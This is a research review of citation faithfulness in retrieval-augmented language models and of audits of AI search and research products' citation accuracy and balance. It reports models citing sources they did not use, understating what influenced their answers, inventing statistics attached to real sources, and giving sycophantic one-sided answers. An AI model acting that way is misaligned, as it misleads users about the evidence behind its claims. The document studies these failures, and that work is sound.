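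Researchers test whether a model used the source it cites by changing the documents it is given. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant facts in the cited document, the model should change its statement or use other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. The paper's experiment tests the second condition.

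### Planting the model's own words in another document

Wallat and colleagues used Cohere's Command R+ and 1,444 questions that people had typed into a search engine. Each question came with five short Wikipedia passages. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it names Carl Weathers and cites documents 1 and 2.
2. The researchers copy the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to the end of a document that the model had not cited for them. In this case they chose a passage about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
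3. The model answers again with the altered document among its sources.
4. If the same words return and the model now cites the altered document for them, the researchers count it as post-rationalisation.

The planted words are usually a name or a short phrase and make no claim on their own. A model that chose its sources by their content would ignore these words. Command R+ cited documents 1 and 2 again and also cited the Nixon passage.

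| Document that received the planted words | Tests | Same statement returned | Altered document cited | Share of returned statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Passage the model had rated relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

In 57% of 476 tests, the model cited a document in which the researchers had planted the model's own words. The paper's abstract reports this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which sounds like a rate for ordinary citations. The 476 tests exclude those in which the model did not repeat its original statement. Across all 702 tests, the figure would be 39%.

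Citing the baited document also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model may well have taken the actor's name from documents 1 and 2, which it still cited. Command R+ cites about three documents per statement, so it could add the Nixon passage and still cite the documents it used. The test does show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a document.

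Wallat and colleagues checked whether the baited documents could have supplied the answer. When the model had cited one, they gave it that document alone. The model produced the statement again in only 14% to 21% of these cases, but it also did so less than half the time when given the documents it had originally cited. The 12% for unrelated passages is easier to interpret than the 57%, because a passage about the *Rocky* films that ends with the words "Carl Weathers" comes close to supporting the claim.

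### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model, and added a control in which the model sees the same documents without the planted words. They subtract one rate from the other:

Attributable rate = share citing the document with the planted words − share citing it without them

The researchers also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the baited passage. For example, the model first cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The researchers then added four words from that statement to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

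In the main version of the test, the researchers add the words to a passage that the model retrieved but did not cite. The control rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original prompt and the model repeats its original answer. For passages taken from another question, the researchers had to run the control, and models cited the unaltered passage in only 0.2% of cases.

The control made a large difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. When the researchers counted any citation to such a passage, the raw rate was 79% to 90%, but it was 100% without the planted words because they had picked passages that the answer cited. When they counted only citations on the matching sentence, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%.

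Khan and Bhuyan used about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions (the source of Wallat and colleagues' questions), QAMPARI and HAGRID are based on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text. The table gives the attributable rate (%) in the main test for the base model and three search agents that other teams trained from it.

| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
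|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base) | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan put the base model's rate at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate across all three Wikipedia datasets is 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. RAGTruth's much lower rate could come from its web passages or its longer answers, and a list of pros and cons built from a web search has both.

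The three agents learned to search through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and didn't penalize citing the wrong passage. None of them cited more faithfully than the base model by a statistically significant margin, and the only significant difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, but it could have missed a smaller improvement. On RAGTruth, the base rate was too low for a 7-point improvement to be possible.

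The researchers also turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but it differed from the setting the agents were trained in. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own documents.

### Why 57% and one in seven are so far apart

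The control does not explain the gap, because it subtracts nothing in the main test. The two studies also found similar rates for unrelated passages on Natural Questions, where Command R+ cited the baited passage 12% of the time and the Qwen model 11%. The rates differ for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, at 57% for Command R+ and 14% for the Qwen model.

Part of that difference comes from what each team counted. Wallat and colleagues dropped the tests in which the statement did not reappear in the answer, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every test. Khan and Bhuyan object to the filter because the planted words also appeared in 60% to 74% of answers when nobody had planted them. Without the filter, the figures are 39% and 14%.

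The number of citations allowed probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two experiments. Command R+ could keep its real source and add another, whereas the Qwen model had to replace it. Wallat and colleagues also planted words only in passages that Command R+ had rated relevant, which would make an extra citation more likely. The models and the choice of words also differed, and neither team varied these features one at a time. A product that puts several links after each con resembles the Command R+ experiment more than the Qwen one.

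Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for both results. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the baited passage did contain the claim's words after the researchers planted them there. The model could have cited it in a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction. Khan and Bhuyan did not check the flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

### Changing the facts in the documents

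In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original value must have taken it from memory. When the passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote the correct year, 1037, and cited two of the passages. But when the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, it followed them and wrote that false date.

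Across six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as claims taken from the passages, so a reader could not have told the two apart by looking for missing citations.

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. An early version left the original dates in the passage titles shown to the models, which roughly doubled the measured rates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when a year was moved by 2 to 5 and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200. The smaller changes are the better guide, because a model should reject an absurd date. The rate also rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when the prompt contained four sample answers with citations instead of none. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the model learns the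 citation format from the samples and so cites more claims, including ones it has no source for.

The researchers also tried automatic support checkers, which did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. They argue that this difficulty is inherent, because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. In this experiment, however, the cited passages contradicted the claims from memory, and a careful checker should have caught mismatches such as 1866 versus 1037. The result mainly shows that these checkers are poor at comparing claims with passages. The general argument holds without this result, because when the source and the model's memory agree, even a perfect checker would give the same verdict whether or not the model used the source.

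That agreement is the usual situation, but this method can't test such cases because it works by creating a conflict. One finding suggests that models may be more likely to ignore a source when they can produce the fact from memory. Qwen2.5-7B ignored the altered passages for 13.2% of the facts it could produce without any passages, against 2.9% of other facts. But it still followed the altered passages for 191 of the 220 facts it could produce unaided, so being able to write a claim from memory is weak evidence that a model did so.

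Another test is to delete a source and check whether the answer changes. But if another passage contains the same fact, the answer can stay the same even when the model used the deleted source. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) describe one question where removing a cited document had little effect and removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. They switched this test off for their full run of 7,405 questions, so they have no estimate of how common the pattern is.

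### What happens inside the model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the internal steps that lead Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to add a citation. They ran each question twice. In one run the document contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other it was a sentence of the same form about something else. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how far this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

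Score = (patched run − irrelevant-document run) ÷ (relevant-document run − irrelevant-document run)

Each term is the strength of that preference. A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored the model's tendency to cite, and 0 means they had no effect.

They found that many parts of the model contribute to whether it cites, and found no single part that controls it. Corrupting one important part could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, while restoring one part typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

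An early step links a name in the document to the same name in the question. The word "Uganda" in the question was the same in both runs, but swapping the model's internal representation of it was enough to restore or break the citation. The representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among those with the largest effect. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow matching and may run alongside the process that produces the answer.

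This fits the planting tests, where a few matching words could lead the model to cite a document, but the evidence that the model checks documents only shallowly is limited. The relevant documents concerned Uganda and the irrelevant ones did not, a difference that a careful reader would also check. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would better test whether the model looks any further. The researchers acknowledge that they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not show that answering and citing are separate processes.

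The researchers could, however, change the model's citations with little effect on its answers. Strengthening the parts of the model they had identified by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the accuracy of the answers. Weakening another set of parts removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. On questions that needed several documents, strengthening the parts raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%. A citation that researchers can produce this way is not good evidence that the model used the document.

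### From short factual answers to cited pros and cons

All these experiments use factual questions, mostly with short answers, and all the models except Command R+ are small. The methods require control over the documents, and sometimes access to the model's internal values, which commercial products rarely give outsiders.

The closest evidence on commercial models comes from their reports about their own answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end by naming any supplied information their answer depended on. The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it and gave the same answer in at most one of four attempts without it. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing would score 0.50.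 Scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged 10% of the suggestions that had influenced it. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but also named 65% of those that had made no difference.

The influence in these tests was a user's suggestion rather than a cited document, and most of these models erred by leaving it out. An unfaithful citation makes the opposite error by crediting a source that did not affect the answer. Zhou and colleagues found this error when they gave the small model Qwen3-8B passages to read, as it often credited passages that had not changed its answer. Asking a chatbot whether it used a source is therefore unlikely to show whether it did.

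Search agents could post-rationalise even though they look things up. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), more than half of the agents' search queries started from ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in the search results. When an agent retrieved evidence for the right answer, it used it less than a third of the time. An agent writing a list of pros and cons could think of a con and then look for a page that supports it.

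Searching this way does no harm if the agent drops the con when it finds no support. Six agents solved an average of 6% of the questions when the researchers removed all the supporting documents, and 26% when they had no search tool and answered from memory. Failed searches evidently changed the agents' answers, though here the agents gave up correct ones. The study did not examine citations.

A direct test on pros and cons would need a different kind of edit, because a claim such as "the desks cost more" contains no date to replace. Researchers could edit the trial cited for a pro so that it reports the opposite finding, then check whether the model drops the point, moves it to the cons or keeps it with the same link. It would make sense to start with familiar arguments, such as less sitting and higher cost, because a model can write them without opening a page.

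## Audits of search and research products: do the sources support the claims?

The experiments on citation faithfulness needed control over what the model read. Auditors of commercial products lack that control, so they ask the product questions, open the pages it cites and compare them with its sentences. This measures how well the citations support the answers but can't detect post-rationalisation.

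### Four search products in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search products, and 34 paid raters checked the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). The team's formulas for these two measures became the standard.

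| Product | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Usefulness, rated 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

YouChat, with a recall of only 11%, accounts for much of the low average. The other three products had an average recall of 65%.

The type of query also mattered. Precision was lowest on essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford (67.8%), and on debate topics (70.3%), compared with 77.4% on factual questions with a short answer. Recall fell further, from 63.4% on the factual questions to 44.3% on the essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that few web pages answer an essay question directly, so the products wrote sentences that none of the pages they found could support. A request for pros and cons is closer to the essay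 and debate queries than to the factual ones, so its precision and recall are probably below the overall averages.

The audit's best-known result is a correlation of -0.96 between citation precision and how useful raters found the answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. But the correlation uses only four data points, one average per product, and recalculating it from the averages in the table gives the same value. The usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 on a five-point scale. A pattern across four products also can't show that the more useful answers from any one product had worse citations.

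Their explanation is more convincing for Bing Chat than for the other products. Bing copied its sources more closely than the others did, which made its citations accurate but its answers sometimes irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated sentences about biological evolution.

### Research tools in August 2025

For the DeepTRACE audit, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine configurations of commercial products. Of these, 168 were on debated topics and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The results date from August 27, 2025. In their ordinary search modes, Bing, Perplexity and You.com had citation accuracy of 40% to 68%. The table lists the results for five research tools and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

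| Product | Sources listed per answer | Listed sources never cited (%) | Relevant statements that no listed source supports (%) | Citation accuracy (%) | Citation thoroughness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| You.com deep research | 57.2 | 66.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 57.5 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
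| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 14.5 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 51.7 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 |

A long list of sources was a poor sign that an answer's claims were supported. You.com's tool listed 57 sources per answer but never cited two thirds of them, and three quarters of its relevant statements were unsupported. GPT-5's research tool did far better than GPT-5 with ordinary search.

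The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in its text but 50.3% in its table. The abstract's range of 40% to 80% matches the text, but nothing in the paper shows which figure is right. The paper also reports 87.5% for GPT-5's research tool on three different measures (thoroughness, the share of relevant statements and the share of sources that were necessary), which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

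Perplexity's figure of 97.5% is hard to reconcile with the rest of its column. The tool wrote about 30 statements per answer, and the judge considered 22.5% of them, or about seven, relevant to the question. If 97.5% of those had no support, an average answer contained about 0.2 relevant statements with any support. Yet the tool made about six citations per answer, and 58% of them, or three to four, were accurate. Most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant, a category meant for greetings and closing remarks. Copilot's 90.2% has the same problem. It is safer to conclude that support varied widely among these tools than to rely on the extreme values.

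### Benchmarks of research tools

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four research tools and twelve models with web search on 100 tasks written by specialists in 22 fields. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted each statement that came with a link, read the linked page and decided whether the page supported the statement. Citation accuracy was 90.2% for Perplexity's research tool, 83.6% for Grok's, 81.4% for Gemini's and 78.0% for OpenAI's. Gemini's reports contained by far the most supported citations, averaging 111, compared with 8 for Grok's.

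Scores for the models with ordinary search ranged more widely, from 39.4% for one of Perplexity's Sonar models to 94.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gives the range in this benchmark as 78% to 94%, which leaves out three Perplexity models that scored lower.

A buyer can learn little about a product's citations from knowing which model it uses, because the software around the model can matter as much. OpenAI's first research tool ran on its o3 model. In *ReportBench* (2025), 78.9% of the tool's cited statements matched their sources, compared with 31.4% for o3 used directly, although both gave about the same number of references. The researchers suspect that the tool has an extra writing stage that keeps citations consistent with the text.

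*DRACO* (2026) comes from Perplexity, whose own tool ranked first. Its 100 tasks are based on real requests to that tool. Each task has about 39 criteria written by experts. Around five of these concern citations, mostly whether the report cites suitable primary documents. On the citation criteria, the best system, Perplexity's tool running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.6%. Gemini's research tool scored 51.5%, and OpenAI's, running on o3, scored 45.8%. A report also loses points for failing to cite a document that the expert expected, so these scores don't measure how many of its citations support their claims.

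Perplexity has an obvious interest in how its product ranks, but the way it chose tasks did not clearly favour that product. It sampled requests that had left its users dissatisfied, and sent back any task on which its tool scored above 90%. The version of the tool that scored 64.6% on citations scored 90.3% on presentation, which covers structure, readability and tone. Readers can judge presentation at a glance, but they have to open the sources to check the citations.

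A report can also fail by hardly citing anything. In *DREAM* (2026), two of three open-source research tools scored close to zero for citation integrity because they rarely linked a claim to a particular source. One of them, Smolagents Open Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, still had the best scores of the three for factuality and writing. Missing citations are easy to notice when a user demands a source for every pro and con, but the product may then attach sources that don't support the points.

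### Where errors enter a long report

*DeepTRACE* and the benchmarks graded finished reports. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal steps of the three highest-ranked open-source research tools on Du and colleagues' benchmark in May 2026. These tools divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. A searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Some tools add other agents, such as one that writes the chapters.

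For each final sentence without adequate support, Hirsch and colleagues traced the error backwards:

1. They compare the sentence with everything the last agent had received. If this material does not support the sentence, that agent made up some or all of it.
2. If the material supports the sentence, they check whether the supporting passages had citations and whether the agent carried those citations over.
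3. If the agent did both correctly, they move back to the agent that wrote the passage and repeat the test, until they find an error or reach the original web page.

| Tool | Citation recall on 20 tasks (%) | Errors that began with the orchestrator (%) | Errors that were invented content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7 | 84.7 | about 31 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 52.6 | about 11 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 100 | 95 |

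In the first two tools, most errors were lost or incomplete citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note, which readers cannot open, although the note may have had a good source. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that did not contain it. Its score for report quality was still close to MS-Agent's.

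The audit attributes a large share of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator, partly because of its tracing method. The tracing starts at the end and stops at the first error, so if the orchestrator drops a citation, any earlier mistake behind the same sentence goes uncounted. The researcher agents made mistakes more often, in 71% of their sampled sentences compared with 31% for the orchestrator.

Agents that condensed one document at a time were the most reliable. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 4% of the extracts it took from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences that summarised all the pages found for a query. A con that combines several sources may therefore be more likely to contain a mistake than one that reports a single source, although Hirsch and colleagues did not test lists of pros and cons. They also left out tables, which many products use to present pros and cons.

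### Right answers with the wrong evidence

People also ask for the pros and cons of something described in documents they upload. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF files that averaged 41 pages. Each model had to answer and mark the area of the page that contained the evidence. It earned credit only if the answer was right and the marked areas either supported it or covered most of the essential evidence.

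GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers but only 59.0 on the joint score, which also requires the evidence to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model overall, scored 86.1 for its answers and 76.0 on the joint score. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 for its answers but 17.5 on the joint score. The answer score is an average grade and the joint score is a pass rate, so the gap between them is not exactly the share of right answers with wrong evidence.

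Ma and colleagues sorted the failures by cause and found that 35% to 52% came from citing the wrong page or the wrong part of it, while only 1% to 5% came from imprecise boundaries around the evidence. Scores were also lower when the evidence was spread over several documents, as it usually is when someone uploads a folder of reports and asks for both sides. GPT-5.4's joint score fell from 61.7 with one document to 55.1 with several relevant ones.

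### The same medical questions twenty months apart

Most audits test products at a single point in time, so they can't show whether the products are improving. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (2026), Ekenci and Altan asked ChatGPT-4o 61 questions in December 2024 and asked ChatGPT-5.6 Luna the same questions in August 2026. Two urologists checked the answers and sources.

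| | December 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate answers (%) | 86.9 | 93.4 |
| High-quality sources (%) | 77.4 | 96.9 |
| Sources that fully support their claims (%) | 80.1 | 86.4 |
| Citations per answer | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The quality of the sources clearly improved. The evidence that they supported the claims better is weaker, because the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.050) and the urologists knew which answers were new. In 2026, six sources (2.6%) did not support their claims at all, and most of the other shortfalls were partial support. A product's choice of sources can evidently improve more than its ability to match them to its sentences.

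ChatGPT gave its references only after it had finished its answer and received a second prompt, "Can you provide references for this information?" Many people ask for sources this way, which can lead the model to look for pages that agree with what it has already written. Nearly all the sources were at least partly relevant in 2026. This is encouraging, but testicular cancer is a favourable topic because it has detailed public guidelines and patients' questions about it mostly have settled answers. The arguments for and against a purchase or a policy are often harder to source.

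### Five news items, three sentences each and a link

The closest case to a request for cited pros and cons is a test by Jean-Hugues Roy, who teaches journalism at the University of Quebec at Montreal and spent a month getting his news only from chatbots. According to Futurism, he gave the same prompt to seven of them every day in September 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Grok and Aria. He asked for the day's five most important news events in Quebec, ranked, each with a short title, a three-sentence summary and at least one source, given as the address of the article itself rather than the outlet's home page.

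The chatbots supplied 839 separate addresses:

- 311 (37%) led to a news article.
- 239 (28%) were incomplete.
- 140 (17%) did not work.
- The remaining 149 (18%) fit the share that Futurism describes as invented sources or links to pages that were not news, such as those of governments and lobbying groups.

The chatbot's summary matched the article in 142 of the 311 cases, which is 46% of the working article links and 17% of all the addresses. The other 169 summaries were partly accurate, inaccurate or plagiarised. A plagiarised summary may agree completely with its source, so the share of links that supported the text was probably somewhat higher than these figures.

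At five items a day each, seven chatbots should have produced at least 1,050 links in 30 days. If 839 is the full count, the chatbots left at least a fifth of the source slots empty. But Futurism's phrase "separate URLs" may mean that Roy counted repeated addresses once, so the shortfall could be smaller or nonexistent.

One of the errors resembles padding. ChatGPT wrote that an incident north of Quebec had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas", but the article mentioned no such debate, and Roy knew of none. A general remark about public debate is an easy way to complete a three-sentence summary, and it could also serve as a con in a list of pros and cons. Roy had no comparison prompt without the fixed format, so we don't know whether the length requirement caused the error.

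Same-day news is also an unusually hard subject. A model can't have learned it in training, and the relevant articles may be new to the search index or closed to chatbots. People have written about standing desks for years, so links in an answer about them should fail less often. But a good product may not have three well-supported drawbacks, whereas a busy province will normally have five news events in a day.

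### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The same three research tools appear in several of these audits, with very different scores for their citations.

| Research tool | Du and colleagues, June 2025 (%) | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 (%) | *DRACO*, February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| Gemini | 81.4 | 50.3 | 51.5 |
| OpenAI | 78.0 | 79.1 | 45.8 |

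Differences across a row partly reflect real changes in the products. OpenAI's tool, for example, ran on GPT-5 in the second audit and on o3 in the third. But the columns also measure different things, so the row for Perplexity doesn't establish that its citations got much worse in the summer of 2025 and then recovered slightly. The same caution applies to OpenAI's tool, which comes last of the three in two columns and first in the other. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons between benchmarks have to allow for the experimental setting, the model version and the definition of each score.

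Audits differ most in how they treat claims without a citation. Du and colleagues check only statements with a link. Suppose an answer contains ten claims and only two have links, both of which support their claims. Its citation accuracy is 100%, but its citation recall, as Liu and colleagues and Hirsch and colleagues measure it, is 20%. The two scores should be closer when a user demands a source for each item, because fewer claims will lack a link.

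The audits also differ in what they count. Liu and colleagues count sentences and citations, Ekenci and Altan count distinct sources, and Roy counts web addresses. Ekenci and Altan rate a source as fully supporting only if it supports every claim it is cited for. A guideline that supports four of the five claims it is cited for therefore counts as partial support, whereas judging each citation separately would give four passes and one failure.

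The audits also treat partial support differently. Liu and colleagues accept a partly supporting citation when other citations supply the rest. Du and colleagues' judge can only answer yes or no, so whether a source that covers half of a sentence counts as support depends on the judge's threshold.

How an audit treats pages that won't open can change its result considerably. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the pages and excluded them, reasoning that users probably could not open them either. Hirsch and colleagues avoided the problem by using the copies that the tools had saved while searching, and they discarded citations to addresses that the tools had never retrieved. Roy kept broken links in his total. If he had excluded the dead and incomplete addresses, 68% of the links he counted would have led to an article instead of 37%.

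When a test uses few tasks, differences of a few points between products may be due to chance. Hirsch and colleagues measured AI-Q's citation recall at 58.7% on 20 tasks and, in a later test, at 64.5% on 50. The standard error of the second figure was 3.9 points.

### How far to trust a model judge

Except for Liu and colleagues, Ekenci and Altan, and Roy, all these researchers relied on a language model to decide whether a source supported a claim or a report met a standard. The DeepTRACE audit alone required about 80,000 verdicts.

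The judge that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used had a correlation of 0.62 with human raters. If the judge and the raters each gave positive verdicts half the time, they would have disagreed on about one case in five. Hirsch and colleagues also report 0.62, but as a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Their judge chose among six labels for each of 50 sentences and matched the final human decision in 76% of cases. Two people working independently had a kappa of 0.71 on the same task, so part of the disagreement comes from its difficulty.

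An imperfect judge can distort a score even when it has no preference among products. If p is the true share of supported citations, the measured share is:

Measured share = p × (share of good citations that the judge accepts) + (1 − p) × (share of bad citations that the judge accepts)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good citations and 20% of bad ones. A product whose citations are 95% good will score 86.5%, and one whose citations are 40% good will score 48%. The judge ranks the two products correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 55 points to 38.5, because it underrates the better product and overrates the worse one.

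The ranking is reliable only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every product. *DRACO* is one of the few studies to check the ranking, by having three models grade the same reports. The leading system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes the ranking as stable across judges, which is true of the top four systems. Lower down, OpenAI's o3 tool beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points when Gemini was the judge but lost to it by 9 when Claude Sonnet was.

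Claude Sonnet gave the two Claude models 10 and 12 points more than Gemini did, and gave no other system more than 5 extra points. This could reflect a preference for text from its own model family, or Gemini could have undervalued something the Claude models do well. There is no way to tell without human grades for the same reports.

The problem persists with newer models. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard that follows the benchmark, lists two scores for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's evaluation, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, gave it 80.4%, while OpenRouter's, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge, gave it 58.8%. The companies ran their tests separately, so the judge may not explain the whole difference, but Steel.dev advises comparing only scores from the same judge.

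Model evaluators agree better with people when judging the overall quality of reports, but this does not show that they can tell whether sources support the claims. In *CompareDR* (2026), a model evaluator agreed with people on 69 of 80 choices between research reports. Du and colleagues found that their judge's preferences matched those of experts about as often as the experts matched one another. A judge can recognise the better report from its coverage and clarity without noticing that a source fails to support one of its sentences.

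The DeepTRACE audit used GPT-5 to judge citations, and GPT-5 also powered the research tool with the best scores. The paper gives a single correlation with human raters for all products combined, so it can't show whether GPT-5 scored OpenAI's tool more leniently than the others.

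## Audits of balance: one-sided answers and false balance

Auditors have to look at the whole answer to judge balance, instead of one citation at a time. Two audits did this and seem to have found opposite faults. Search and research products often gave only one side of a disputed question, while chatbots answering health questions sometimes presented two sides where the evidence supports only one.

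### One-sided answers to leading questions

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues took the DeepTRACE audit's 168 debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that sets out the arguments on disputed issues. The questions are leading, such as "why should we ban bottled water?" The audit counts an answer as one-sided unless a model judge finds at least one statement on each side.

| Product | One-sided answers (%) | One-sided and strongly confident (%) | Relevant statements per answer (approximate) |
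|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 124 |
| You.com deep research | 63.1 | 19.6 | 24 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1 | 5.6 | 7 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7 | 16.4 | 14 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1 | 11.2 | 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 5 |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the average number of statements by the average share that the judge considered relevant. Both averages include the audit's 135 expert questions. Some of the percentages for one-sided answers can't come from exactly 168 answers, so a few answers are probably missing.

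In two products, the research mode gave one-sided answers less often than ordinary search. The rate fell from 69.7% to 54.7% for GPT-5 and from over 83% to 63.1% for Perplexity. Copilot's research mode had a rate of 94.8%, higher than any ordinary search mode in the audit. The research tools generally wrote more cautiously than ordinary search. A judge graded the tone of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as strongly confident. About 28% of the one-sided answers from GPT-5's research tool were strongly confident and none of Copilot's were, so cautious wording doesn't show that an answer has covered the other side.

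The two tools with the highest rates of one-sided answers also had the fewest relevant statements. An answer with three relevant statements has little room for an opposing point. The scoring rule also counts an answer as one-sided if it takes neither side, so some of Copilot's and Gemini's answers may have been neutral or nearly empty.

That can't explain the result for GPT-5's research tool, which wrote well over a hundred relevant statements per answer. In more than half of its answers, the judge found nothing on one of the two sides. Either the tool heavily favoured the side suggested by the question's wording, or the judge rarely counted a passing concession as an opposing point.

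In the paper's own example, the researchers asked GPT-5's research tool why bottled water should not be banned. The section on the environment opened by saying that a ban is meant to reduce plastic waste, then argued against one. It stated that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, and that one university's plastic waste rose by 8.5% after a ban because students bought other drinks. It also conceded that bottled water's environmental impact is "real". The answer's score depends on whether the judge treats the opening sentence and the concession as neutral or as points for a ban, since a single such point changes the score. The researchers compared the judge with people on tone (a correlation of 0.72) and on factual support, but they report no such check of how it sorted points into pro and con.

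When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked the same tool why bottled water should be banned, it mostly argued for a ban. They call this sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's view at the expense of the facts, and warn that it could create echo chambers. But a question doesn't always reveal the user's view. A student preparing for a debate might ask for the case against a ban and want only that. A one-sided answer misleads readers if they take it for an assessment of the whole question, which is easy to do with a long report full of citations.

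### Two sides where the evidence supports one

The other audit used questions that raters could judge against scientific evidence. Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute for Biomedical Innovation and colleagues published it in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the team tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. It collected 250 answers by asking each chatbot ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

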